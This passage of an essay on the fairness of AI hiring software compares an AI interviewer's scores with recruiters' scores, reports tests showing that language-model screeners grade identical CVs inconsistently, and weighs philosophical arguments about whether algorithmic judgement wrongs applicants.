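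In the table, "minority applicants" are mostly Black and Hispanic. The last three rows show how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| | AI's scores | Recruiters' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Men among the top tenth | 42.2% | 62.9% |
| Minority applicants among the top tenth | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| Got a new job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
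| Found work, if unemployed | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Held a senior job | +6.1 | −1.2 |

Avery's team conclude that the AI predicted careers at least twice as well as the recruiters did. That slightly overstates the difference for new jobs, where the ratio was 1.8 (7.2 against 3.9). It understates the difference for the other two outcomes, because the recruiters' scores did not reliably predict either. But neither the AI nor the recruiters predicted much. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and the recruiters' scores explained less than 1%.

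Getting a job is also an imperfect sign of ability. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used this interview platform, so some applicants may have found work because the same AI scored them highly for another company. The data also do not show how well anyone performed once hired.

The recruiters' marks had familiar faults. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first (correlations above 0.80, against roughly 0.5 for the AI), and the later answers added almost nothing to their predictions. Their marks also drifted and became less predictive over the day, and nearly half of them fell between 3 and 4.

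The AI gave women and minority applicants higher marks than the recruiters did, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each group. This does not prove that the recruiters were prejudiced, because the AI could have been too generous. Its scores predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women, but that could be true even if the AI added a fixed bonus to every woman's mark. The recruiters could see or hear the applicants, while the AI had only their words, which is one reason to suspect the recruiters of bias.

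An applicant could not have noticed any of this. She might think the procedure was fair because a recruiter paid attention to her, without knowing that he marked her interview at the end of a long day.

### Worse than it seems

People tend to think of software as consistent, and a fixed formula is. But many newer screening products use language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can grade the same CV differently on two runs. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 report by the British campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two such products, Talenteria and Manatal. Staff created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to each.

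| What the software scored | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's CV (Talenteria) | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV (Talenteria) | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV written by ChatGPT (Manatal) | 55% | 78% |
| Legal officer's scripted interview (Talenteria) | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

These differences could decide who gets an interview. When the testers told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, two of the ten identical legal officers scored below that. The software failed to apply the rule and left those two unsorted, along with a third who had scored 7. Both products also preferred CVs written by ChatGPT, even one that had a placeholder instead of a degree.

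The tests were small, and the testers used free trials. Manatal gave eight of the ten copies of one CV the same score. The interviews also differed slightly. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the AI interviewer made up different follow-up questions each time, and the staff gave the same polite, evasive answer to all of them, which may have sounded worse after some questions than others.

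In a reply to the group, Talenteria (2026) wrote that it had since moved to newer models and let recruiters override the score. It also pointed out that qualified people weigh the same CV differently. That is a reasonable objection, because the testers did not ask any recruiters to score the CVs. When Avery's four recruiters marked the same 100 interviews, their scores correlated at only 0.66. The tests show that software can be inconsistent, but not that it is less consistent than people.

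In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), another audit, all four language models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. The score that separated shortlisted from rejected candidates ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model, so a recruiter who changed models and kept the old cut-off would change who got through. Models can still be accurate when candidates clearly differ. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. But employers often have to choose between similar CVs, and the paper found that models did worse on those.

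### Buying the feeling of fairness

A company that wants its decisions rated as fairer can improve them or only make them look fairer, which is usually cheaper. It can add a polite reason to the rejection letter, offer an appeal that never succeeds, or have an employee approve the software's list without reading it. Reviewers often defer to software anyway. The experiments on appeals suggest that even an appeal that never succeeds might improve ratings, because participants were not told how often appeals succeeded.

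Being open about an algorithm can make people rate it as less fair. Starke and colleagues report that when Lee's team explained how an algorithm had divided goods, people who could now see that the shares were unequal thought the algorithm less fair. Wang, Harper and Zhu found that unequal error rates lowered an algorithm's ratings more when its makers were more open about it. A company whose sole concern is ratings therefore has a reason to explain its decisions only when the explanation is flattering.

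A company could also choose a style of explanation that reassures people and hides the kind of unfairness its software has. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested four styles on more than 160 people. Some increased confidence in an algorithm's fairness, and different styles exposed different kinds of unfairness.

Experts can be misled too. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, are used after a model has made a decision to estimate which facts influenced it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how a company could build a discriminatory model for which both methods give innocent reasons. This is called fairwashing, and it can deceive even an auditor who sees every decision the model makes, if the auditor relies on such explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

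Explanations can do more good when they go to the person making the decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a parole experiment in which charts showed decision-makers the AI's bias. Such a chart would probably make the software look worse to a prisoner, but it shows the decision-maker a bias to correct.

Genuine checks can also give false comfort. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, complains that makers of hiring software advertise the bias audits they have passed but have not let independent researchers test whether the software picks good workers. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a recorded video interview, one product gave the recording a much higher score. A product like that could treat men and women identically and still be useless. Avery's team partly answers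 the complaint by testing a commercial product against candidates' later careers, but they tested only one product.

### Can software wrong someone who doesn't mind?

So far, being treated unfairly has meant that the software was inaccurate, inconsistent or biased. Some philosophers argue that a judgement by software can wrong people even if it has none of these faults and nobody objects.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, starts from the idea that defendants have a right to "be treated as an individual". Risk scores seem to violate it, because they predict what one person will do from what similar people did. Jorgensen does not think the right forbids statistics, or that it requires decisions tailored to each person, which software with enough data could provide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

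1. The state must be able to justify its enforcement of the law to each person subject to it. Good average results are not enough.
2. It can justify burdening people because of a prediction only if they can know which facts the prediction uses and can choose to avoid them. Any burdens they cannot avoid must bring those same people greater benefits.
3. The usual tools for predicting street crime rely on facts such as age, neighbourhood and income, which people mostly cannot choose.
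4. Therefore officials who use these tools to decide on searches or bail wrong the people they judge.

None of the premises is about feelings, so the conclusion applies equally to a defendant who trusts the software. The argument also differs from the complaint about reductionism, because adding more information about the defendant would not help if it were the wrong kind.

Jorgensen ties this right to criminal law, but allows that the interest behind it may matter elsewhere. It applies only partly to hiring, because a rejected applicant can usually try another company, whereas a defendant cannot choose another state. This difference shrinks if many employers use the same software. The warehouse applicant would have some complaint under the second premise, because nobody told her that a gap in her CV would count against her, and she could have avoided the gap only by leaving her father without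 care.

Fritts and Cabrera (2021), in *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem*, make an argument about hiring itself. They were responding to a survey of 484 personnel professionals, whose most common ethical worry about hiring software was that it would dehumanise recruitment. By this they think the professionals meant taking the human out of the process, which is milder than the mechanistic dehumanisation that Haslam describes. Their argument has four steps:

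1. Employers have a genuine relationship with applicants, and obligations to them.
2. In human relationships, people value one another in complex ways that nobody can state exactly.
3. A hiring algorithm replaces these with artificial values, which its programmers supply and which have precise weights.
4. Therefore replacing recruiters with algorithms takes something valuable out of the relationship. This counts against doing it, though other considerations may outweigh it.

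Their example is a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood and learns that an algorithm will judge her audition. Even if she gets the job, the victory may feel hollow, because her dancing did not move anyone.

But this dancer minds, and a dancer who only wanted the job would not find the victory hollow. The argument needs to show that the second dancer has still lost something. Suppose a man has software write his affectionate letters to a friend. The friend has lost something even if she never finds out. The example supports Fritts and Cabrera, but it depends on deception. If she knew about the software and liked the letters just as much, it would be harder to say what she had lost.

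### Do people do any better?

Recruiters also judge people by type. One who distrusts a gap in a CV is generalising from other people with gaps, usually without any statistics. This only shows that the wrong is not limited to software. It does not refute any of Jorgensen's premises, because the same standard applies to officials. Jorgensen objects to cash bail, for instance, whether a judge or a risk score sets it.

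It weakens Fritts and Cabrera's argument more, because it undermines the second premise for ordinary recruitment. A recruiter who fills in a scoring sheet and lets the first answer determine the rest is hardly responding to the whole person. The premise is plausible for an audition but much less so for the first sift of a thousand CVs. Fritts and Cabrera themselves suggest that employers might limit algorithms to screening.

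Their third premise is also dated. A language model does not have neat weights that a programmer chose, and Privacy International could not find out how either product turned a CV into a number. But this opacity makes things worse on Jorgensen's account, which requires people to know what counts. The two arguments conflict here, since Fritts and Cabrera think human values are valuable partly because they can't be spelled out. Defendants need to know the criteria they are judged by, even if dancers may want judges who can be moved in ways they can't explain.

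A second reply is that prejudice is an indignity too. Fritts and Cabrera accept this, and imagine a second panel of judges who have each had a bad experience with someone who looked like the dancer and are unmoved by the same performance. The capacity that lets judges be moved also lets them be prejudiced. The reply does not dispute Fritts and Cabrera's premises, but it can outweigh their conclusion, and the lower marks that Avery's recruiters gave women suggest that it is sometimes a strong objection.

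The same reply, that software is less biased on average, does not by itself answer Jorgensen, whose first premise rules out justifying a burden by average results. The reply would succeed if the people who bear the burden were also the ones who gained from the reduced bias. Jorgensen also warns that if a high risk score is enough for a harsh decision, but officials can still be harsh without one, the software's bias is added to theirs.

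Finally, people can choose software. Most of the Filipino applicants who chose their interviewer picked the AI. Someone who understands both options and prefers the software has plausibly given up a recruiter's attention by choice, so Fritts and Cabrera's conclusion has little force in her case. But the choice has to be real. The Indian borrowers who blamed themselves for harsh loan terms did not mind either, partly because they had few alternatives. Defendants have no choice, so this reply does not affect Jorgensen's argument.

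### Why perceptions still count

Lindermayr and colleagues argue for using ratings of fairness alongside audits of the software, even though the ratings can be wrong and companies can manipulate them. On their view, a fair system has to pass formal tests and also seem fair to the people it judges, because otherwise those people will not trust it or regard it as legitimate. Lindermayr and colleagues have not yet collected data, but the litigants in arbitration did accept awards more readily when they thought the procedure was fair. Acceptance is only welcome if the decision deserves it, so the opinions that matter most are those of people who know how the system works.

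People's opinions of a procedure also affect who applies. Avery's recorded interviews put women off more than men, so the applicant pool was about five percentage points more male than the pool with no interview. An employer who saw only that the AI gave women higher marks would think the procedure was good for them and miss that it had put some of them off applying. An audit of the scores would also miss this, because it covers only people who were scored.

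Applicants are poor judges of whether a process was biased or inconsistent, but they can say much more reliably whether the questions were relevant to the job, whether they could correct a mistake, and whether anyone answered their letter. Narayanan argues that the lack of such protections does more harm than audits for discrimination reveal. In the Netherlands, officials used software to help accuse people of welfare fraud, often without giving them an opportunity to appeal, and the resulting scandal led the whole cabinet to resign.

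Narayanan thinks the main harm of dubious hiring software is that it demeans people by making them perform for a machine. Employers use it mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build it. Formal definitions of fairness don't capture this difference because they apply to one system at a time. If the warehouse company had software interview its shift managers and a person interview its executives, an audit of the software could find nothing wrong, but the shift managers could easily report the difference if asked.
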